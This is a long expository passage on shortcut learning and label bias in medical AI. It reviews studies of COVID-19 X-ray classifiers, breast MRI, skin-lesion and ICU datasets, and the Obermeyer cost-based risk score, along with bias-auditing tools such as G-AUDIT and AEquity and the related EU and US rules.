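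DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. The positives were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14. They also assembled a second dataset that seemed safer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. But the negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a later period.

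DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The internal AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995, which fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. An announcement by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, describes this as accuracy falling by half. More precisely, the models lost 47% of their advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, in one direction and 60% in the other. Using a single region had therefore not solved the problem.

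The team first tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap, so model size was not the cause. Another possibility was that the positive X-rays from scientific papers showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were labelled from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

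DeGrave and colleagues examined the models in three further steps because a drop in performance on an external test does not show which clues a model used.

The first analysis used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm, where radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19.

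Next, they trained networks to turn negative images into convincing positives and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but often changed the markers and image borders too. The COVID-19 models usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so they must have relied on at least some of the changed features.

Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. In one pair, they swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's output for the negative image rose by 13.85 on a log-odds scale, from −13.86 to −0.01. The probability of COVID-19 is:

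probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The marker therefore raised the model's estimate from about one in a million to almost 50%. Very few of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. The positive image's score fell only from over 99.99% to about 99% after the swap. These results come from individual images, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect but not how large the effect usually is.

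Even the external scores may overstate how well the models detect COVID-19. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and positive patients were positioned differently from negative ones in similar ways. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from these shared clues.

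The models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. The larger harm was wasted research effort. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

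Changing the training method cannot fix a perfect overlap between source and diagnosis, because no example in the data separates the two. The remedy is to collect the data differently. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* provides some support for this. It describes automated tests for specific shortcuts, which found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, was also the source of the Spanish positives, so a dataset can evidently pass such a test and still create a shortcut when someone combines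 it with negatives from elsewhere.

### SpurBreast: building the correlation in on purpose

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this kind of overlap to see which clues a model would use. They used breast MRI scans instead of X-rays, from more than 900 patients at one university hospital. All the patients had breast cancer, so the model had to distinguish scan slices with a tumour from slices without one.

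For each experiment, the researchers chose a feature, such as the strength of the scanner's magnet. They took all the tumour slices from patients scanned at one strength and all the tumour-free slices from patients scanned at the other. The validation set, which developers use to choose between models, had the same link. The test set was a random sample of other patients, without it. A ResNet-50 network had these accuracies:

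| Feature linked to the label | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Magnet strength | 99% | 52% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |

The models that had learned least about tumours had the highest validation scores. When the clue was magnet strength, the model labelled every image from the weaker scanner as a tumour and every image from the stronger one as tumour-free. People cannot see the difference between the two scanners' images. Ten repeats with different patients gave the same result for magnet strength and for orientation.

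Ethnicity also predicted the label perfectly in the training data, but it did much less damage. It was presumably harder for the network to detect than the scanner was, so the network learned more about the tumours themselves. Counting how often each feature occurs with a label would give all four features the same score, so an auditor also needs to know how easily a model can detect each one.

### Does a model that can recognise race use it?

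Race may be easier to detect in a chest X-ray than ethnicity is in a breast scan. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which human experts find very difficult. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had separately reported that X-ray models underdiagnose some disadvantaged groups more than others. Underdiagnosis here means calling a sick patient healthy:

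underdiagnosis rate = sick patients labelled "no finding" ÷ all sick patients

The error is serious if a hospital uses the model to decide who sees a doctor first, because the patient may go to the back of the queue.

It is tempting to combine the two findings and conclude that models recognise a patient's race and then use it to judge illness. Glocker and colleagues replied that the first step does not establish the second. To test whether a disease model encodes race, researchers typically keep its internal representation and train a new final layer to predict race from it. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, one reflecting disease (h₁) and one reflecting race (h₂):

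disease score = 3 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

The new layer could predict race very well from h₂, even though the disease score does not depend on race. Zech and colleagues had the same difficulty with their hospital detector and resolved it by varying the pneumonia rates.

Underdiagnosis gaps can also arise when a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in two groups but gives one group lower scores overall. A single cut-off would then miss more sick patients in that group, even though the AUCs were the same. The gaps may also reflect differences between the groups in age or severity of illness.

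*In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), a review of medical imaging datasets, reports that training a new layer is not enough to settle the question. Combining several methods gives better evidence, such as resampling the test set, training a network on disease and race together, and inspecting its internal features. Elsewhere, however, the review says that models encode characteristics such as sex and that this leads to bias. It assumes the link between encoding and bias that Glocker and colleagues question.

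Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) compared many models at several hospitals. Models that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. Training methods that removed the shortcut could close the gaps at the original hospitals, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals, where models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer. These correlations make it harder to dismiss encoding as harmless, but they cannot show that any particular model uses race. Glocker and colleagues are right that detecting race in a model's features does not prove the model uses it, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that strong encoding is still a good reason to investigate further.

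The cause of the gap between men and women is also unclear. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that balancing the data did not remove it, and that studies have ruled out under-representation, physical differences such as breast tissue, and shortcuts such as chest drains. Less is known about the effect of wrong labels. Measurements of underdiagnosis depend on the label "no finding", which is often given to follow-up images of patients already under treatment. If that happens more often in one group, part of a measured gap could come from the labels.

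### What the documentation leaves out

Most of these questions require information that the datasets lack. Only two of the 23 chest X-ray datasets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discuss, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, report patients' self-described race. Research on racial bias in chest X-rays therefore depends heavily on a few American collections. White patients account for 60.7% of the samples in MIMIC-CXR and 56.4% in CheXpert.

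Known faults are also hard to look up. Researchers usually report a shortcut or a labelling error in a separate paper, and the dataset's page may never mention it. CheXpert was released without a datasheet, the standard description of how a dataset was made and what its limits are. Some of its creators later wrote one, but the original dataset page does not link to it.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues have built a public database that connects datasets with later findings. The first version covers chest X-rays and skin lesions, and links 16 datasets to 24 pieces of later work. These 24 include useful additions, such as organ outlines, as well as evidence of shortcuts, so the numbers are not a fault rate. Nobody has yet measured what share of medical imaging datasets have undocumented shortcuts.

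They also suggest an easy check that needs no new labels, which is training a simple model on the patient and hospital information alone and seeing how much the images add. Zech and colleagues did a version of this when they ranked patients by hospital, but only after outside reviewers had commented on their analysis. The ranking scored 0.861 without any images, so the X-rays added only 0.07 to the pooled model's score.

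## Skin lesions and hospital records: searching a dataset for shortcuts before training

Researchers found the shortcuts in chest X-rays largely by hand. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has automated part of this search. Their method, G-AUDIT, checks each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, before anyone trains a model for the medical task. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues tested it on skin images, clinical notes and intensive-care records in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). The study was later published in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

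### Utility and detectability

A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute helps predict the label and the model can work out the attribute from its input. G-AUDIT scores these two conditions separately, as utility and detectability.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, which is the uncertainty about the label that disappears once the attribute is known:

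utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no label with equal chances of either answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Imagine a collection in which half the skin lesions are malignant and half the images come from clinic A. If 80% of clinic A's lesions are malignant and 20% of the other clinic's are, the two variables agree 80% of the time. The uncertainty that remains once the clinic is known is:

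H(malignant | clinic) = −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits

The clinic and the diagnosis therefore share 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. This scale rises slowly at first, so low scores can be more important than they look:

| How often two balanced yes-or-no variables agree | Mutual information |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 63% | 0.049 bits |
| 80% | 0.278 bits |
| 95% | 0.714 bits |
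| 100% | 1 bit |

Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the scores for chance, because an attribute with many categories will seem to share some information with almost any label. Their published figures are therefore not in plain bits, and the table gives only a sense of scale.

Detectability is measured as the mutual information between the attribute's true values and a network's predictions of it from the image, text or record. The dataset is split into several parts, and a network trained on the other parts predicts the attribute in each one, so that every example has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it.

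Neither score is enough alone. Ethnicity predicted the label perfectly in one of the breast-scan experiments but did limited damage, presumably because it was hard to detect. A network may detect a patient's race easily in a chest X-ray, but race is no use as a shortcut if the disease is equally common in every group in the data.

### When to hold the diagnosis fixed

A network can sometimes predict an attribute by recognising the disease. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, a network could guess age better than chance by spotting cancer, even if the images contained no other sign of age. When the disease affects how the image looks, Drenkow and colleagues train one network on benign lesions only and another on malignant lesions only, then pool the predictions. Neither network can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute, because all the lesions in its set have the same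 diagnosis.

The same precaution is a mistake when the input affects the label, as when a patient's condition determines whether they survive. Suppose that of 1,000 intensive-care patients, 100 have severe injuries, 100 have an infection and 10 have both, which is the overlap expected by chance. Suppose also that everyone with either problem dies and everyone else survives. Of the 190 patients who die, 100 are injured and 90 are not. Only 10 of the injured have an infection, compared with all 90 of the uninjured. Among the dead, infection status therefore strongly predicts injury, although the two are unrelated in the full group. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as death in this example, a collider, and analysing its values separately creates this false association.

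An auditor therefore needs to know or assume the direction of influence. That direction was unclear for the clinical notes, so the researchers calculated detectability for both directions and found only small differences.

### Estimating the possible loss

A developer cannot tell from a utility of 0.05 how much worse a model could perform, and the scores are hard to compare between datasets. The researchers therefore offer an optional test with an artificial marker that a model cannot miss, such as a watermark in a fixed place, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table.

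The marker initially matches the label in every training example. The researchers then reverse it in a randomly chosen share of examples, which lowers its utility, and train a model at each level of utility. They test each model twice, first on data where the marker has the same relationship to the label as in training, and then on data where it always indicates the wrong label. The difference in AUC between the two tests approximates the most a model could lose by relying on a real attribute of the same utility.

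In the skin images, the highest-ranked attributes had enough utility for this worst-case loss to reach about 0.2 in AUC. Some attributes in the intensive-care records had enough utility for a similar loss. A drop of 0.2 would lower a good model's AUC from 0.90 to 0.70.

Real losses would usually be smaller, because a clue is more likely to become useless at a new hospital than to point consistently the wrong way, and real attributes are harder to detect than a watermark. But the test uses one marker at a time, while a real dataset may contain several clues that a model can combine. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) gives a better idea of ordinary losses. It covered 207,487 patients in 13 clinical datasets and found that the usual tests overstated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average.

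### Skin images: the camera matters more than the patient

The ISIC 2019 collection has 25,331 training images of skin lesions. Drenkow and colleagues reduced the task to telling malignant lesions from benign ones and left out images with missing attributes, so the audit covered somewhat fewer. They scored seven attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
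| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before training, so the network could not use the original height directly and must have used other traces. ICT&health gives the example of two clinics, one for patients at high risk of skin cancer and the other a general practice with far fewer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one often put rulers in its pictures to track how lesions grew. A model could learn to associate the ruler or the camera with cancer, and then do badly on a patient's smartphone photograph.

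Skin-cancer models have learned shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that gave 40% more false positives when clinicians had drawn marks on the skin.

The researchers also gave a trained skin-cancer classifier a new final layer to predict each attribute, the same test that others had used for race in chest X-rays. It identified the year with an F1 score of 0.981 and the height with 0.948. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) As with race, this does not prove that the diagnoses depended on the information, because nobody changed the apparent camera in an image and checked whether the diagnosis changed. The audit shows that ISIC 2019 offers a shortcut, and the marker test shows that a model can perform much worse when it relies on a conspicuous shortcut of similar strength.

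### Clinical notes and intensive-care records

The clinical notes came from Johns Hopkins, where earlier researchers had collected 5,201 short passages to study stigmatising language about patients. Each passage contains a word that may signal bias, with ten words on either side. The word "claims", for example, suggests doubt in "The patient claims to brush their teeth" but not in "insurance claims". Three separate tasks covered language about a patient's credibility, compliance with medical advice, and appearance or demeanour.

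Drenkow and colleagues compared the patient's race and sex and the medical specialty of the visit. Specialty had the highest utility in the compliance and appearance tasks. All three attributes had low utility in the credibility task, although sex was more detectable in that task than any attribute was in the other two.

Race and sex may still matter despite this ranking, because specialty is partly a proxy for both. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that learned to associate paediatric notes with stigmatising language would treat notes about Black patients differently, even without detecting race.

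The intensive-care data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The researchers extracted 34,386 patient records with 40 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments in the first 24 hours, to predict which patients would die. Missing values were among the most detectable attributes. A missing temperature was especially easy to detect because the dataset recorded it as a negative number. Some treatments, including ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, were also highly detectable.

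A missing test result can be informative if doctors order the test only for patients they are worried about. But hospitals differ in which tests they order and how they record missing results, so a model that relies on missing results has partly learned one hospital's practices. Ventilation is harder to judge because, like a chest drain, it shows that a doctor has already acted, but it is also evidence of severe illness and is part of a standard severity score.

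### What the scores can miss

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. The ruler, the easiest example to understand, was not among the seven attributes in the skin audit, and at best the method could flag it indirectly through the year or the image size. The chest X-rays had no label for drains until after a radiologist had noticed the pattern, so Drenkow and colleagues seem too optimistic when they write that their procedure would automatically detect problems like this, which earlier researchers found by inspection.

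The score of 0.000 for skin colour means that skin colour does not help predict malignancy in this dataset, but a model could still be less accurate on some skin colours than on others. A collection with 9,900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and with 20% of lesions malignant in each group, would also have a utility of zero for skin colour, yet it would contain only 20 malignant lesions on dark skin for a model to learn from. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an AUC gap of 0.07 between the lighter and darker halves of the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin type.

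Scoring attributes one at a time can miss shortcuts that combine attributes. If the malignant images showed men at one clinic and women at another, and the benign images showed the reverse, sex and clinic would each have a utility of zero, but together they would predict every diagnosis.

An attribute with a high score is not necessarily a shortcut. Age, for example, had the highest utility of any patient characteristic in the skin audit, but a dermatologist would reasonably consider it. The researchers leave experts to decide which attributes are shortcuts, so the audit produces a list of possible shortcuts in order of priority.

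A single detection method can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) compares 12 methods, all given attribute labels, for finding shortcuts in a medical model's internal representation. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the 12 still reported one, so requiring at least seven to agree would have prevented the false alarms. But that rule would miss weak shortcuts, since only five methods detected the smallest one tested.

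### AEquity: which group is harder to learn

G-AUDIT looks for clues that a model might exploit. AEquity, from researchers at Mount Sinai and elsewhere, compares how hard it is to learn from different patient groups' data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then tries to rebuild it. They train it on increasing numbers of examples from one group, plot the error, and use the curve to estimate how many examples the group needs. AEquity reports the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a difference of 1 means one group needs twice as many examples as the other.

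If the groups differ greatly for one label and little for another, the first label may mean something different for each group, and the second may be a better choice. In health insurance data, the values for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. The team needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, to find this.

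AEquity can also guide data collection. If combining the groups does not make the data harder to learn, the developer collects equal numbers from each. If it does, the developer gives priority to one group. Gulamali and colleagues tried this on nine findings in chest X-rays and report that it reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%. The underlying scores are less impressive than these percentages:

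| Finding | White patients | Black patients | Reported reduction in gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29.0% |

Atelectasis was a success, since the model improved a lot for Black patients and didn't get worse for anyone. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the model got worse for White patients. For consolidation, it got worse for everyone. With a larger and more accurate network, AEquity recommended no change for four of the nine findings, and most of the other changes were small.

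The team also applied AEquity to a US health survey of 47,261 people and reduced the racial gap in predicting deaths by up to 80%. They did so partly by predicting death within five years instead of one, so the two models predicted different outcomes. The reason for collecting more data from Black people is unclear. The paper describes the combined data as harder to learn than either group's, but it reports a value of 7.00 for both the combined data and White people's data, and 6.6 for Black people's. The published procedure gives priority to the group with the higher value, which here is White people. The smaller gap may still be real, but these figures do not explain why the choice worked.

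AEquity requires data on each patient's group, and it cannot show why a group is harder to learn. The team mentions more advanced illness due to poor access to care as one possible reason, but they would need data on access to test it. AEquity would not have identified the camera in the skin images, and the two tools are best seen as complementary.

### Searching without attribute labels

Some newer methods look for shortcuts that nobody has recorded. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) start with a trained image classifier and images with ordinary class labels. They cut the images into patches and separate the network's internal activity into about ten recurring patterns, which they call concepts. One concept might respond to feathers and another to the sea.

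They then examine the classifier's mistakes. For each one, they calculate a small change to the internal activity that would make the correct answer more likely, and record which concepts this change switches on or off. Consider a waterbird on land that the classifier has called a landbird. The feathers are already there, so the easiest correction is to add the sea. For a landbird on water that the classifier has called a waterbird, the easiest correction is to remove it. The score for a concept is the average of two rates:

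bias score = ½ × (how often it is switched on for missed cases + how often it is switched off for false alarms)

Each rate is net of changes in the opposite direction. If the correction adds a concept in 70% of missed waterbirds and removes it in 60% of false alarms, the concept scores 0.65. The team treats any score above 0.55 as suspicious, a threshold they chose using datasets whose shortcuts they already knew.

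On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts mostly matched backgrounds. Removing them from the network's activity, without retraining it, raised accuracy on the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%, so the choice of concepts mattered. On the celebrity faces of CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The evidence there is weaker because the results of removing random concepts varied widely, averaging 45.4%.

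The CelebA concepts also show why a person has to look at the output. The known shortcut for blond hair is gender, but the concepts correlated only weakly with it, and the patches seemed to show the shape and length of hair. These may be partial clues to gender, which is spread across a whole face and hard to capture in small patches.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distance instead of mistakes. In their example, most circles are red and most stars are purple. If a network represents colour more strongly than shape, a purple circle will be closer to the average star than to the average circle, and such misplaced examples reveal the shortcut. In a simplified mathematical model with two classes, they prove that this works when:

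(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

Here ρ is the share of examples in which the clue matches the label, and B is the strength of the clue relative to the real feature. A clue that matches 95% of the time needs to be only about 1.05 times as strong as the real feature, but one that matches 60% of the time must be more than 2.2 times as strong. The method therefore suits strong correlations and may miss weaker ones. In real data, an example could also be misplaced because it is unusual or mislabeled.

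Both methods need a network that has already learned the task, so neither is strictly an audit before training. A developer could use little compute to train a trial model to meet this need. Vitry and colleagues' method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, which is a problem when the test images contain the same shortcut and the model scores nearly perfectly. The COVID-19 models, with internal AUCs above 0.99, would have provided few mistakes.

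### The legal duty to examine data

Examining training data for bias is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers developers who train "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. They must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

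The wording of Article 10 is broad enough to cover a camera shortcut, which could endanger patients without discriminating against any group. But it specifies no method or threshold, so a developer could satisfy it with a method like G-AUDIT or a very different one. Gulamali and colleagues argue that representative data is not enough, because bias can also come from the choice of outcome. Article 10 also permits developers to process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data would not be sufficient. Without that permission, many developers could not calculate the scores for race.

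Under the Act's original text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states had to approve the change, so developers should check the Act's current consolidated text for the binding dates.

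## Health-care costs as a measure of need: an audit of the prediction target

G-AUDIT and similar tools look for attributes that predict a label and take the label as given. But a label can be recorded correctly and still be the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They traced how the choice of label affected which patients one hospital enrolled.

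### What the score was for

Many hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the tool in the study as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum.

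At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their own doctors to consider enrolment.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. Cost was a reasonable label because insurers record it precisely, sicker people generally need more care, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Predicting cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

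### Patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally sick on average. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

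The patients' health measurements showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

Black patients accounted for about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those with scores above the 97th percentile. Comparing patients with equal scores shows that the second share should have been even higher, but an auditor who compared only the two shares might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

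The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how much higher the Black share of patients above the cut-off would be. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%.

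The second figure is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted. A real algorithm would not have that data in advance. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group.

### Accurate for cost, unfair for need

A score is calibrated for cost if patients with the same score later have the same average cost, whatever their race. This score was nearly calibrated. At the median score, average costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

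An invented example shows how such a score can still be unfair. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care a year for a White patient but only $2,000 for a Black patient, and that a model predicts everyone's costs perfectly:

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 4 | $10,000 |
| Black | 4 | $8,000 |
| White | 5 | $12,500 |
| Black | 5 | $10,000 |

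The two patients with a predicted cost of $10,000 both cost $10,000, so the model is calibrated for cost. But the Black patient has five conditions and the White patient has four. If the programme takes everyone above $9,000, it accepts the White patient with four conditions and rejects a Black patient who also has four. A more accurate cost model would not help, because this one already predicts cost without error.

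Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, actual spending averaged $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and hospital surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Leaving race out of the algorithm did not keep this gap out of its predictions, because past costs and treatments already reflected the difference in care.

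Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to suggest two main reasons why Black patients received less care, but did not measure either. Poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, who may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust of doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

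The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one a developer wants. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year versus 4.9). If this left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap in need was larger than the gap reported in the study.

### Changing the label

The researchers next trained three models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. For the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest, the table gives their share of all costs and conditions among the test patients, and the percentage who were Black:

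| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as similar, which is a little generous, since the model trained on chronic conditions captured about a quarter less of the total costs than the one trained on total costs. But it captured almost as much of the avoidable costs, which are the ones a care programme can hope to reduce, and it nearly doubled the Black share.

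This is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity, because the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same. The study also compared the hospital's enrollment decisions with two alternatives. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little or none of the bias. The study did not follow the patients who missed out to see whether their health suffered.

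### The manufacturer's response

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include similar improvements in a later version of the product.

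In October 2019, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but hospitals were using its predictions to decide who needed care. The company also said that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which doctors could then address.

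### A reanalysis, and later rules

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. They trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 predictors, while the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race.

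They then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients. The extra information made the larger model better at predicting spending but worse at finding sick people, although developers usually assume that more information can only help. The larger model used race and the commercial algorithm, Impact Pro, did not, so the comparison does not test Impact Pro directly.

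Cost-based scores remained in use after 2019. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said many of the algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias. Outsiders cannot easily check the current products because most are proprietary. A related formula sets payments to private Medicare Advantage insurers, which account for more than $450 billion of spending a year. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two fairer versions of that formula.

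Since 1 May 2025, a US federal rule has prohibited health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025). The definition includes tools that assess a patient's health or eligibility for care (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*), so it appears to cover scores like this one. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported in 2025 that the health department had changed its priorities and removed several online compliance guides. A federal court later struck down the provisions on gender identity, but the department said in June 2026 that the rule's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

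### The income cut-off in the Adult dataset

Researchers also use labels that others chose when they test methods for making models fairer. More than 300 papers on fairness have used Adult, a table of 48,842 people from a 1994 US government survey. The task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table records only whether they do, so researchers can't use it to check the effect of a different cut-off.

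Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Retiring Adult* by rebuilding the table from its source. The documentation mentioned only a "1994 Census database", so they first had to work out which survey the data came from. They then searched its more than 400 variables for matches to Adult's columns. They matched 13 of the 15 columns exactly and recovered records for 49,531 people, including their actual incomes.

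In 1994, 76% of Americans earned less than $50,000, as did 88% of Black Americans and 89% of women. A model that always predicted an income below $50,000 would therefore be right at those same rates. This largely explains why a simple model trained on the Adult dataset is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. The higher accuracy for these two groups doesn't show that the model serves them better.

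Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000 and retrained the model each time. They measured two kinds of disparity:

- Demographic parity compares how often the model answers "yes" for each group.
- Equal opportunity compares how often it answers "yes" for people in each group who really do earn more than the cut-off.

Both disparities changed substantially with the cut-off, and so did the apparent value of methods for reducing them. Removing a disparity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high cut-offs, so few people qualified that estimates of equal opportunity became too uncertain to compare the methods properly. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same method by changing only the cut-off, which is unrelated to the method.

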